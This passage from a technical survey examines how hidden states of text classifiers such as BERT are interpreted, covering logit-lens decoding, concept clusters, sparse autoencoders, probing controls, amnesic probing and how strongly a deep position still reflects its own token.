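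Short overlap lists establish neither plausibility nor faithfulness, even though they look sensible. A method that highlighted irrelevant words would score perfectly if it picked different ones for each class. If the classifier uses "Reuters" as weak evidence for two topics, a faithful method should list it under both.

### The language-model head in middle layers

Pre-training fitted the language-model head only to last-layer states, but Hou and Castanon use it at layer 6 or 7. They reason that each layer outputs weighted combinations of the same original features, so the states of all layers lie in one space. They add that the head learned from an enormous amount of text, so it should be able to translate any point in that space. In their conference slides, they call this last step a conjecture.

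The layers share a space only in the sense that their states all have 768 features. Feature 412 may have a different meaning in layer 6 than in layer 12, although the residual connection makes some continuity likely. Fine-tuning creates another mismatch, since the head comes from the pre-trained model and the states come from the classifier. Hou and Castanon reply that fine-tuning changes the lower part of the model very little.

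Researchers use the same shortcut on generative models, where it is called the logit lens. *DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023) credits it to a 2020 post by nostalgebraist. The logit lens applies GPT's final output step to a middle layer's hidden states to show which next word the model would predict if it stopped there. This assumes that each layer refines the previous layer's prediction. A later version, the tuned lens, first adjusts the states with a learned linear map and a constant, and Langedijk and colleagues cite a report that this gives more reliable results. If the adjustment helps, then the output step alone decoded some of the states incorrectly.

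BERT's head predicts the word at a given position, while GPT's predicts the next word. In GPT, the state at "big" would therefore decode into words that might follow "big". Decoded Grad-CAM relies on a head that recovers the input words, so it would need changes before it could explain a classifier built from GPT or Llama.

Langedijk and colleagues extended the idea to models with two parts, an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that writes the output. The decoder normally receives the encoder's last layer. DecoderLens gives it layer i instead and lets it write a complete answer:

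DecoderLens(w, i) = Dec(f(Enc(w)_i))

where w is the input and f is the normalisation that usually follows the encoder. None of their experiments involves a text classifier, but they show how easily decoded states can mislead a reader.

One experiment tested Flan-T5, a question-answering model with 24 encoder layers, on the capitals of 193 countries. With normal capitalisation, some middle layers gave more correct answers than the last one. For Colombia, layer 12 of the mid-sized model produced "The capital of Colombia is Bogotá", layer 16 a remark about how friendly Colombians are, layer 19 "Buenos Aires" and layer 24 "bogota". The decoder could probably use the states of some layers but not others, and produced fluent text even when it could not use them. It is unlikely that the model found the answer, lost it and found it again.

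A second experiment supports this reading. Langedijk and colleagues trained small models to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The decoder produced well-formed answers from the encoder's first layers, but they were correct no more often than chance. It also produced correctly formatted answers from random noise. The format therefore came from the decoder and was not evidence about the hidden states.

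Middle layers were more informative. With layer 3 of 6, the decoder could solve formulas that only list which variables are true and which are false. It failed on formulas with "exclusive or", in which the value of one variable depends on another, and usually treated each variable separately. Noise would not produce this pattern, so these errors probably do reflect what the states contained.

Langedijk and colleagues call the underlying problem representational drift, meaning that earlier layers may represent the same information differently, in a form the decoder can't use. In DecoderLens, drift produces an empty or absurd answer, so the user can tell that something is wrong. Drift also affects Decoded Grad-CAM, but it is harder to notice there because it only changes the weights D_ij, and the heatmap looks as orderly as before.

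### From words to groups of words

Even a perfect heatmap doesn't show how the model represented the highlighted words. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "trump", which can be a verb, a family name or part of the name of a tower. A highlight on "trump" looks the same in all three cases, but the hidden state differs because it depends on the context. Context mixing adds this information to the hidden state, though it also makes it harder to say which word a score belongs to. To make the information readable, some researchers translate hidden states into concepts, which are groups of word uses that the model represents in similar ways.

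Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) laid the groundwork in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*. They ran about 210,000 words from news sentences through BERT-base and sorted each layer's hidden states into 1,000 clusters. To form the clusters, they repeatedly merged the two groups whose union least increased the spread within groups. Three annotators looked at 279 clusters from the last layer, along with the sentences the words came from, and judged 243 (87%) to be meaningful.

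Some clusters reflect finer distinctions than a grammar would make. BERT separated decimal numbers that stood for percentages from those that stood for sums of money, although the numbers looked alike. Another cluster combined words for female relatives with "housekeeper", "maid" and "nanny", along with "housekeeping" from a sentence about disability benefits that mentioned no woman. A heatmap could highlight "housekeeping" but couldn't reveal its association with the other words in the cluster.

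The 87% figure relies on a generous definition of a meaningful cluster, under which a shared ending such as "-est" was enough. When Dalvi and colleagues required 90% of a cluster's words to have the same part of speech, only 30% of the last layer's clusters qualified, or 50% when they used nine broad part-of-speech categories. They also left out very frequent words and function words, which probably excludes "not". The model had no classification task, so the clusters show how BERT groups words but don't explain why it would label a review as positive.

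Like vector length, the clusters depend on the scale of the features, because rescaling a feature changes the distances between hidden states even if every prediction stays the same.

### LACOAT

Yu and colleagues turned these clusters into explanations of single predictions. Their method, LACOAT, works on a fine-tuned classifier and one layer at a time:

1. Cluster the hidden states of words in the training texts, and for whole-text classification the [CLS] states too. For film reviews they used 400 clusters.
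2. For a new text, compute Integrated Gradients at the chosen layer and keep the top tokens that together account for half of the total attribution.
3. Assign each of these tokens' hidden states to a cluster, using a classifier trained on the clusters from step 1.
4. Show the members of the cluster, and ask ChatGPT to summarise what they have in common with the new text.

For one negative review, the top token at RoBERTa's embedding layer fell into a cluster of favourable and unfavourable comparatives and superlatives. At layer 6, the cluster contained negative adjectives and adverbs. At layer 12, it contained [CLS] states, and Yu and colleagues illustrate it with five training sentences chosen at random from the cluster.

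They recommend the last layer as the most informative and use it for most of their evaluation. With a [CLS] head, [CLS] is the only position with any attribution at that layer, as with the gradient methods. A last-layer explanation of a review's label is therefore a group of similar training sentences and, unlike a heatmap, doesn't point to any word in the review.

Precedents can expose errors. BERT classified one negative review as positive, and the cluster behind the decision mixed praise such as "manages to charm" with complaints such as "never quite lives up to its promise". A user who sees that mixture has reason to doubt the label. When Yu and colleagues replaced "laughing" with "kidding" in the review, BERT classified it correctly, and the new cluster consisted of criticisms.

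Yu and colleagues had four annotators judge LACOAT's explanations of 50 predictions, 22 of them wrong. By the average rating for each prediction, the clusters helped the annotators understand 44 predictions and hindered them on none. ChatGPT's summaries, which are the easiest part of the explanation to read and the least tied to the classifier, helped with 17 predictions, only one of them wrong. The researchers didn't tell ChatGPT the predicted label, because when they did, it justified the label whether or not the prediction was correct.

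In a second comparison, the annotators ranked LACOAT above or tied with both Integrated Gradients and another concept method for 89% of the samples, though agreement among them was only fair.

To test faithfulness, Yu and colleagues averaged the hidden states in the chosen cluster, subtracted the average from the text's last [CLS] state, and ran the classification head on what remained. For RoBERTa, this changed the following shares of predictions:

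| Task | Cluster average subtracted | Random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| Toxic comments | 46.4% | 0.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The random vectors, which had the same length as the cluster average, are a weak comparison. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to any given direction, with a typical cosine of about 0.04. Subtracting it therefore barely changes a class score, whether or not the cluster is important.

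The cluster average, by contrast, must contain much of what separates the classes. In RoBERTa's last layer, 95% of the sentiment clusters consisted almost entirely of words and [CLS] states from reviews with the same label. Subtracting any "positive" cluster from a positive review might therefore reverse the label. The study does not report whether subtracting other clusters of the same class has a smaller effect, which would be needed to show that this particular cluster explains this particular prediction.

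The assignment in step 3 adds another source of error. For BERT on film reviews, the assigned cluster was correct for every held-out state at the embedding layer but for only 68% at the last layer, where the user would see the wrong group of examples in almost a third of cases. The right cluster was among the top five in 94% of cases, so the mistakes often lead to a close neighbour.

### Sparse autoencoders

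Clustering puts each hidden state into one group, although the state of "dull" may represent a negative adjective, a negated phrase and a word about films all at once. A sparse autoencoder allows for several concepts per state. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state h from a few directions out of a large set:

z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column d_m of W_dec is a direction in the space of hidden states, and z_m measures how strongly concept m is present. Researchers hope each direction will correspond to something a person can name, which single features of a hidden state often do not.

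If a linear head follows immediately, the rebuilt state splits the class score among concepts in the way a class activation map splits it among places:

w_c · ĥ = Σ_m z_m (w_c · d_m) + w_c · b_dec

A concept's share is its strength multiplied by the weight the head gives to its direction. The split is exact for the rebuilt state, but it leaves out whatever the autoencoder did not rebuild.

Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, designed ClassifSAE, a sparse autoencoder for text classifiers. It works on one hidden state per text, the [CLS] state in BERT and the state just before the label in generative models. To the usual training they added a small classifier that has to predict the model's own label from a subset of the concepts, which pushes the concepts relevant to the task into that subset. They also added a penalty on concepts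 that are active in more than 10% of texts.

They compared ClassifSAE with four other methods on seven models and four datasets, covering news topics, film reviews, offensive posts and the sentiment of tweets. They set each method to find 20 concepts. To measure a concept's effect, they removed it from texts in which it was active and counted how often the label changed. To measure interpretability, they used another language model to calculate how much more similar those texts were to one another than an average pair of texts, in standard deviations. The table gives averages over the four datasets for the smallest and the largest model.

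| Method | Labels changed, BERT | Similarity, BERT | Labels changed, Llama 3.1 8B | Similarity, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassifSAE | 9.9% | 0.45 | 17.6% | 0.37 |
| HI-Concept | 29.7% | 0.18 | 7.3% | 0.10 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.6% | 0.25 | 2.4% | 0.39 |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 2.0% | 0.31 | 16.0% | 0.07 |

HI-Concept trains its concepts to have a large effect on the prediction. In BERT, it changed the label three times as often as ClassifSAE, but the texts that shared a concept were less similar. Le Bail and colleagues conclude that methods must trade influence against interpretability. That holds for BERT, but in Llama, ClassifSAE beat HI-Concept on both. Le Bail and colleagues also state that ClassifSAE had the highest similarity in every case, but in their averages for Llama, ConceptSHAP scored slightly higher.

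The similarity scores are low in absolute terms. Even with ClassifSAE, two texts that share a concept are less than half a standard deviation more similar than an average pair. The measure probably favours concepts about topics, because texts about football resemble each other more than texts that share a sarcastic tone. No one rated the concepts by hand.

With BERT, the 20 concepts were enough to reproduce 98% of the model's predictions, so translating hidden states into concepts lost little that matters for the label. But ClassifSAE describes a whole text by a list of concepts and doesn't show where in the text they occur. Le Bail and colleagues mention that few methods link concepts to both the input and the output. A user could learn that an article was classified as technology news because of a concept for cybersecurity, but not which words activated that concept.

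Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, preserve where each concept appears in the text by applying the autoencoder to the state of every token. Their tool, SAEfarer, uses 6,144 concepts to analyse a BERT classifier for AG News, with at most eight active at any token. It draws a coloured line under each token to show how strongly a chosen concept is active there, producing a heatmap for that concept instead of for all the evidence together. One concept responds to the first number in a sports score, another to mentions of two Nintendo consoles, and another to hostages.

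SAEfarer also collects all the texts that activate a concept and compares the model's labels with the correct ones. Users can then rank concepts by how often the model makes a particular mistake when the concept is active, such as labeling a technology article as business news. This is probably the clearest advantage over highlighting. A heatmap explains one prediction, so a user would have to compare many heatmaps to notice that the same kind of phrase keeps causing the same error.

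The underlines need careful reading, however, because a name based on a concept's strongest examples may not fit the weaker ones. This is one way people misread single units of a network. One concept responds strongly to the Space Shuttle, but also weakly to a sentence in which someone was "shuttled" away from neglect. Another responds most strongly to nuclear weapons and more weakly to international conflict in general.

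Five doctoral students who work on interpretability tried the tool for half an hour each. They rated it as easy to use, with an average of 79 out of 100 on a standard questionnaire, but some doubted the quality of the concepts and some had trouble reproducing them. If a user copies a highlighted snippet into the tool's test field, the concept may respond differently, because words outside the snippet influenced the original states. The line under a token shows where a concept is active, but the words that activated it may be elsewhere in the article, so Hou and Castanon's objection applies to concepts too.

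Kerrigan and colleagues add that their rankings show only correlation. A concept can be active mainly in articles that the model labels "sports" without influencing the label.

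## The view that hidden states show what a model holds, not why it decided

Kerrigan and colleagues' caution applies to everything a hidden state contains, not just to concepts from an autoencoder. In the two-word example, the [CLS] state was (3, 1) and the class weights were (0, 2). Suppose the first feature records the text's topic. Inspecting the state reveals the topic, but setting that feature to zero leaves the class score at 2, while setting the second to zero lowers it to 0. Sceptics argue that much of a real hidden state is like the topic in this example, easy to find but irrelevant to the label.

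There is good reason to expect this of BERT, because it learned to predict missing words before it was fine-tuned to classify reviews, and fine-tuning need not erase what it learned. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) also cites experiments by Ravichander and colleagues in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require.

### What a probe shows

To find out what hidden states contain, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of a word, such as its part of speech, from the word's hidden state. High accuracy on new texts suggests that the state contains the property. But *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if the hidden states preserve everything about the words, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them, so its accuracy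 may reflect what the probe has learned rather than how the model represents language.

Their control tasks measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dull" might count as a plural noun in every sentence. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

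selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tried several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates BERT and uses recurrent layers:

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

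All three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 units is almost as good at learning random labels. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. With a linear probe, ELMo's second layer had slightly lower accuracy than the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise.

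Some researchers dispute the use of control tasks to judge probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks do not resemble language, since a word such as "love" can be both a noun and a verb in real text but has only one label in a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. It questions the assumption that a model's representations contain nothing that helps with random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how much information is needed to transmit both the probe and the labels it predicts.

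Researchers still use controls, adapted to the shortcuts a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes states from a model's written reasoning to predict which will work when transplanted. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could make these predictions from position alone. The paper's control therefore assigns one random label to all states at the same position, which a probe can predict only by detecting the position.

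Even a highly selective probe shows only that the hidden states contain information about a property, not whether the rest of the model uses that information.

### Removing a property

Amnesic probing does test this. Elazar and colleagues remove a property from the hidden states and observe how the model's predictions change:

1. Train a linear probe, with weights W, to predict the property from the hidden states.
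2. Project each state h with a matrix P chosen so that W P h = 0, which leaves this probe nothing to work with.
3. Train a new probe on the projected states and repeat, until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Run the rest of the model on the resulting states.
5. As a control, remove the same number of random directions from the original states and compare the damage.

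In the two-word example, this procedure would remove the topic by setting the first feature to zero. The class score would stay the same, which would show that the model didn't use the topic.

Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT's last layer and measured how well BERT still predicted words. In the experiment below, BERT could see the words it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

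| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The phrase boundaries are the sceptics' best example. The probe for phrase starts is 26 points more accurate than guessing, yet removing that information did not harm word prediction. Removing the information about names made word prediction 11 points worse, although the probe for names is only 7 points more accurate than guessing. Across all six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

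The result applies to only one place in the network. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may already have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the words BERT had to predict, removing phrase boundaries did the most damage in layers 5 to 7. Reading layers one by one can also mislead in the opposite way, because a property may be recoverable from every layer but matter more in some. With the words visible, a probe could recover part of speech from every layer with over 80% accuracy, but removing it did the most damage in layer 11, where performance fell by 41 points.

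Damage from removing a property is stronger evidence that the model uses it when the method removes little else. To remove grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 directions from a space of 768 dimensions, which left little other information. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments with this method (INLP) and two that change the hidden states less. Mean projection removes only one direction per class, the difference between the average state of that class and the average of all the others. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. Each cell gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after removing the property, then after removing random directions.

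| Method | Grammatical relations | Part of speech (45 classes) | Part of speech (12 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7%, 4.7% | 14.6%, 4.9% | 73.0%, 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5%, 94.0% | 65.4%, 93.9% | 86.9%, 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8%, 93.7% | 71.0%, 94.0% | 90.2%, 94.0% |

With INLP, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those results don't show whether BERT uses them. With the gentler methods, targeted removal always did more harm than random removal, and removing grammatical relations lowered performance by 7 to 15 points instead of 85. BERT appears to use these properties, but much less than the original figures implied.

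Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the phrase-boundary experiments because the data were unavailable. But INLP removes too much, which can't explain why removing phrase boundaries did no harm. More seriously, all three methods remove only what a linear probe can find. Elazar and colleagues removed properties from earlier layers and saw later layers recover them. This matters less when the removal comes after the last layer, where by their account only a linear step remains.

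Both studies concern word prediction. The closest equivalent for text classifiers is the work of Le Bail and colleagues, in which removing any one concept also left most labels unchanged.

### Information that the answers don't reflect

Work on newer models adds to the evidence that hidden states hold more than a model's output shows. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared layers as sources of features for 32 text-embedding tasks, in which a separate program works from the model's vectors. Intermediate layers consistently gave stronger features than the last one. Since each layer works only from the output of the one below, some useful information must disappear on the way up or become harder to use. A heatmap of a middle layer could display such information prominently even though it never reaches the classification head.

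Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, also found the clearest signals in middle layers. They trained probes to recognise what a model was doing at each step of its written reasoning, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes on Qwen3-8B's hidden states scored 0.94, against 0.85 for a classifier that used only the words and 0.72 for one that used only the position. The hidden states therefore add some information, but the text alone accounts for most of the probe's performance. Jeong and colleagues also blocked attention to earlier reasoning, which changed the hidden states. This shows that earlier reasoning influences the hidden states, but explaining a prediction requires evidence of how the hidden states affect it.

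Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) found the largest reported gap between states and answers in *Structured but Silent*. They asked three questions about each request to an AI assistant: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it changes something in the world, as booking a flight does. They trained linear probes on the hidden state of each request's last token, taken before the model had written anything. They also gave the models the definitions and four examples, and asked them to answer the same three questions. The table gives the share of 920 test requests with all three answers right.

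| Model | Probe on hidden states | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 59.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8% | 69.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 92.5% | 54.4% |

The probes' advantage over the models' own answers does not show that the models held the correct answers internally but failed to output them. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs in the request, with no access to hidden states, scored 83.3%, which also beats every model's own answers by at least 13 points. Its advantage, like much of the probes' advantage, must come from training on 1,600 labelled requests when the models were given only four.

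The probes' lead over text-only methods is better evidence about the hidden states. On the main test, the probes beat the best of three such methods by 6 to 9 points. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes scored 58% to 62% and the text-only methods 36% to 39%. One of these requests mentioned a report called "Current Stock", which suggests a need for live data, but the requested figure was already in the text. The hidden states thus make information available that is hard to get from the wording alone. Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use this information when they choose or run tools, and they say that such a test would require intervening on the states. Their study supports the claim that information can be present in the hidden states without appearing in the answers, but not the stronger claim that the models ignore it.

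### A feature that seems to change its meaning

Sceptics separately object that people may misidentify what a single feature, often called a neuron, represents. Vijayakumar's survey describes an experiment by Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), reported in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They took the last [CLS] state of some 620,000 sentences from four collections and looked for the sentences with the highest values of a given feature.

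For feature 221, the top sentences from the question-answering site Quora were questions about the meaning of song lyrics and titles. The top sentences from Wikipedia were about historical events and mostly began with a date. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described people taking something out of a briefcase or a pocket. A researcher who had only one of these collections would have come up with a convincing but wrong account of the feature.

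Annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single features, 82% of those for random directions (which mix all the features together), and only 14% of the sets of random sentences. So the patterns were real, but a random mixture of features produced them just as often as a single feature did. In Bau and colleagues' image network, by contrast, mixing the filters removed most of the nameable concepts.

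The survey's explanations, that datasets are peculiar and that similar sentences lie close together in BERT's space, come from this study. Bolukbasi and colleagues supported the first with a linear classifier that identified a sentence's dataset from its [CLS] state with high accuracy. A few unusual sentences also recur among the top-ranked sentences, much as outlier dimensions dominate measures of length. The most distant 1% of Quora sentences filled 48% of all top places, though the illusion persisted without them. Concept clusters are less prone to this problem because they rely on closeness instead of a direction.

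Some directions did keep their meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences by each feature's value and checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent. This happened in all four collections for 1.9% of feature-word pairs, far more often than expected by chance. The word "not" was associated with 77 features in this way. The [CLS] state therefore does contain information about negation, but a map of any one of those features would show only part of it.

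The model had no fine-tuning for classification, and training for one task might give some features a more stable meaning.

### Feature visualisation for BERT

Image researchers often create an input from scratch so that they don't depend on a particular dataset. They adjust random pixels step by step to increase a neuron's activation, and the result may show stripes or a texture. Bäuerle and Wexler tried this with text in *What does BERT dream of?*. A pixel can change gradually from green to red, but there is no text halfway between the words "green" and "red". Their program therefore started with weighted mixtures of words and gradually forced each mixture towards a single word.

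The results were unpredictable. The search often failed to reach the neuron's original activation, even though it started from real sentences that activated the neuron strongly. In one case, the program discarded "hands", the word that would have activated the neuron most, while it was still working with mixtures. In another, "for" activated a neuron strongly but the words with the most similar embeddings did not, so small steps could not guide the search toward it.

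Bäuerle and Wexler had more success with whole layers. They saved a layer's activations for a sentence and searched for words that would reproduce them. They recovered most of the sentence from early layers, but in the words recovered from later layers, "sites" became "venues" and "duties" became "interests". This supports the sceptics' distinction, because the method shows what a layer retains about a sentence without involving any prediction.

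Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, dropped the requirement that the input be made of real words. They searched for the vector that most activated each of 924 neurons across BERT's 12 layers. These vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best real words produced 1.3, about 3% as much. In Jacovi and colleagues' convolutional networks, the best real phrases came within 30% of the best artificial phrases, which were still made of words. The vectors also didn't resemble words. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.12, less than the similarity between "sofa" and "unit".

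Groups of neurons gave clearer results. Baeumel and colleagues took the neurons that a given word activated most, relative to each neuron's maximum, and searched for the vector that best activated all of them together. The word nearest to that vector was never the original word when they used 10 neurons, but it was in 67% of cases when they used 250. They acknowledge that the test is somewhat circular because they used the word to choose the neurons.

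They also warn that the search may have found adversarial inputs, vectors that activate a neuron strongly but lie far from anything the model normally receives. The 3% figure may then reflect those unusual vectors more than what the neuron does with text. The experiments don't support reading a single feature of BERT as a word, but they used single words and a model without fine-tuning, so they don't rule out neurons that respond to phrases or to sentiment.

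### The argument for input attribution

Someone who wants to know which words led to a label may not need hidden states. Bastings and Filippova (2020) made this argument about attention weights, mostly in older recurrent classifiers, in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. They observed that researchers who used attention as explanation usually wanted to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction. The intended user was usually a developer, who needs a faithful account even if it looks strange. Saliency methods are designed to attribute a prediction to the input. They typically cover the whole calculation from the word embeddings to the output, whereas attention weights describe one point in the middle, where the representations may already have mixed information from several words.

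Convenience is also not a reason to prefer attention over saliency methods. Bastings and Filippova note that computing the gradient with respect to the embeddings takes one line of code, and many saliency methods need only one forward and one backward pass.

They do not discuss heatmaps of hidden states, but most of their argument also applies to them. A map of vector length at layer 7 leaves out what happens in layers 8 to 12. Gradient × activation at layer 7 includes the effect of those later layers but is open to Hou and Castanon's objection about context mixing. Attribution to the embeddings avoids both problems. Malkiel and colleagues' ratings fit this, since people preferred explanations from the embeddings to those from the last layer. But in Hou and Castanon's results on SST-2, scores from layer 7 did better than gradient scores from the embeddings.

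Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that saliency methods have limits. They worry, as others do, that removing words produces unnatural texts, and they note that some methods have proved unreliable. They consider a list of separate word scores an explanation "only in a very narrow sense". They also accept that other goals call for other methods. A developer who already knows that "dull" mattered may want to find out whether the model registered the negation. That is a question about the hidden states, and it can't be answered with a score for "dull".

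### Interventions as a reply

Defenders of hidden states can reply that the sceptics' own experiments offer a way to find what a model uses to make its predictions. If removing a property from the hidden states changes the predictions and removing random directions does not, the model uses that property. Amnesic probing tests properties such as part of speech in this way. Differentiable masking, a method De Cao and colleagues introduced in 2020, tests positions instead. It learns which states can be replaced without changing the prediction, so the prediction depends on the states that must stay. Bastings and Filippova single it out as going beyond saliency because it reveals in which layer a model has identified the important inputs and where it stores the important information.

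Suppose a classifier correctly labels "Not a dull minute." as positive, and replacing the state of "dull" changes the label at layer 3 but not at layer 9. By layer 9, the label no longer depends on that position, presumably because its information has moved elsewhere, perhaps into the [CLS] state. Neither a heatmap of the layer 9 states nor a single score for the input word would show this.

Those who give this reply concede the sceptics' main point, that the values in a hidden state don't reveal whether the model uses them. Finding that out takes an experiment, and a heatmap based on one shows the experiment's results, not the layer's output. Direct reading was attractive because it took little work, and this approach loses that advantage, since someone has to train probes or masks and run the model again on altered states.

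Interventions also leave some ambiguity. Bastings and Filippova cite an argument that causal explanations require changing one thing while everything else stays the same, which may be impossible in a deep network. An intervention can easily destroy more than its target, as INLP shows, and a replaced state, like a text with missing words, may be unlike anything the later layers processed in training. Redundant evidence also makes results hard to interpret. If either adjective in "a dull, boring film" is enough for a negative label, replacing the states of just one would not change the prediction, and a method that keeps only what the prediction needs could highlight either word with equal justification.

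## Whether a position in a deep layer still stands for its word

The strength of Hou and Castanon's objection to untranslated heatmaps depends on how much information about a word remains at its position after several layers. Researchers have measured this, and their results at first seem to contradict each other.

### Four tokens and an even mixture

Suppose that a text has four tokens, and that every layer keeps half of each position's state and replaces the other half with the average of all four states. At the start, each state consists entirely of its own token. One layer later, the token supplies the half that the layer kept and a quarter of the other half, which makes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. After l layers, its share is

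0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^l

| Layers | Share of the position's own token | Share of each other token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.438 | 0.188 |
| 6 | 0.262 | 0.246 |
| 12 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

By layer 12 the four states are almost the same, so a heatmap would show four nearly equal scores whichever word held the evidence. In a text of n tokens, the share falls towards 1/n.

Real transformers mix positions less evenly than the example does. Attention can draw mostly on one or two positions, or on the position itself. A large attention weight also adds little when the vector it multiplies is short. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) cites a finding that models can give high weights to such vectors, particularly those of frequent, uninformative words. The residual connection adds the whole old state. How much the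 old state contributes depends on its length relative to what attention adds, so the example's figure of one half is arbitrary.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured this balance. They split the output of a layer's attention half into the part that comes from the position itself, through attention or the residual connection, and the part that comes from all other positions. The context-mixing ratio compares the lengths of the two parts:

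r = ‖context part‖ / (‖context part‖ + ‖own part‖)

The measured mixing ratios were considerably below 0.5, so a single layer preserves more than it mixes in. But small amounts of mixing accumulate across layers. If each of twelve layers kept 80% of a state, only about 7% of the original would be carried through directly.

### Recovering a token from its hidden state

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues tested whether a hidden state still reveals which token it started from. They ran 408 sentence pairs (21,723 tokens) through BERT-base without fine-tuning. For each layer, they trained a map from a token's hidden state to its input embedding, then found the input embedding in the same text that was closest to the result. They counted the token as identified if that embedding was its own.

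A linear map identified 93% of tokens from the last layer's states. Even without a map, the states stayed close to their own tokens' embeddings up to layer 4, but the success rate fell steadily after that.

The test is easier than it sounds, because the lookup chooses among the few dozen tokens of one text instead of BERT's whole vocabulary. The input embedding also includes a vector for the token's position in the text, so a state could be matched to its token by position alone, even if it retained nothing about the word. Brunner and colleagues reply that earlier work found BERT discards much of its information about position after layer 3, while tokens remain identifiable through the last layer.

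How BERT stores a token's identity changes with depth. A map trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70% of tokens in layers 11 and 12, whereas a map trained on layer 12 worked at least as well on most earlier layers. This is mildly encouraging for Decoded Grad-CAM, which applies a head trained on last-layer states to middle layers. But that head predicts words, while these maps reconstruct embeddings, so the head may still fail on middle layers.

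### How much of the state the token supplies

To measure a token's contribution, Brunner and colleagues computed how strongly the hidden state at position j in layer l, written e_j, responds to small changes in each input embedding x_i. They then divided by the total over all tokens:

c_ij = ‖∂e_j / ∂x_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂e_j / ∂x_k‖

Their texts averaged 58 tokens. The table compares the median share of a position's own token with its share in the even-mixture example for a 58-token text.

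| After layer | Measured median share | Even mixture of 58 tokens | Positions where another token contributes more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 50.9% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 3.3% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 1.7% | 30% |

BERT mixes more than the example in the first layer and much less afterwards. After the last layer, a typical token still contributes about six times an equal share to its own position, and at 70% of positions it contributes more than any other token. Hou and Castanon's claim that scores no longer correspond to the words after the text passes through a layer is therefore too strong for the early layers, where the position's own token always contributed the most. The claim is more plausible for layers 6 and 7, where their method worked best.

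The two measures add up contributions differently, which partly explains why the token's share after one layer is only 30.6% while a mixing ratio below 0.5 suggests that it supplies more than half. Suppose a token contributes a vector of length 10 to its own position, and 57 other tokens each contribute a vector of length 1 in unrelated directions. The 57 vectors largely cancel, so their sum has a length of only about 7.5. The mixing ratio is then 7.5 / 17.5 = 0.43, which leaves 57% for the token itself. For the same state, adding up the individual lengths gives the token only 10 / 67, or 15%.

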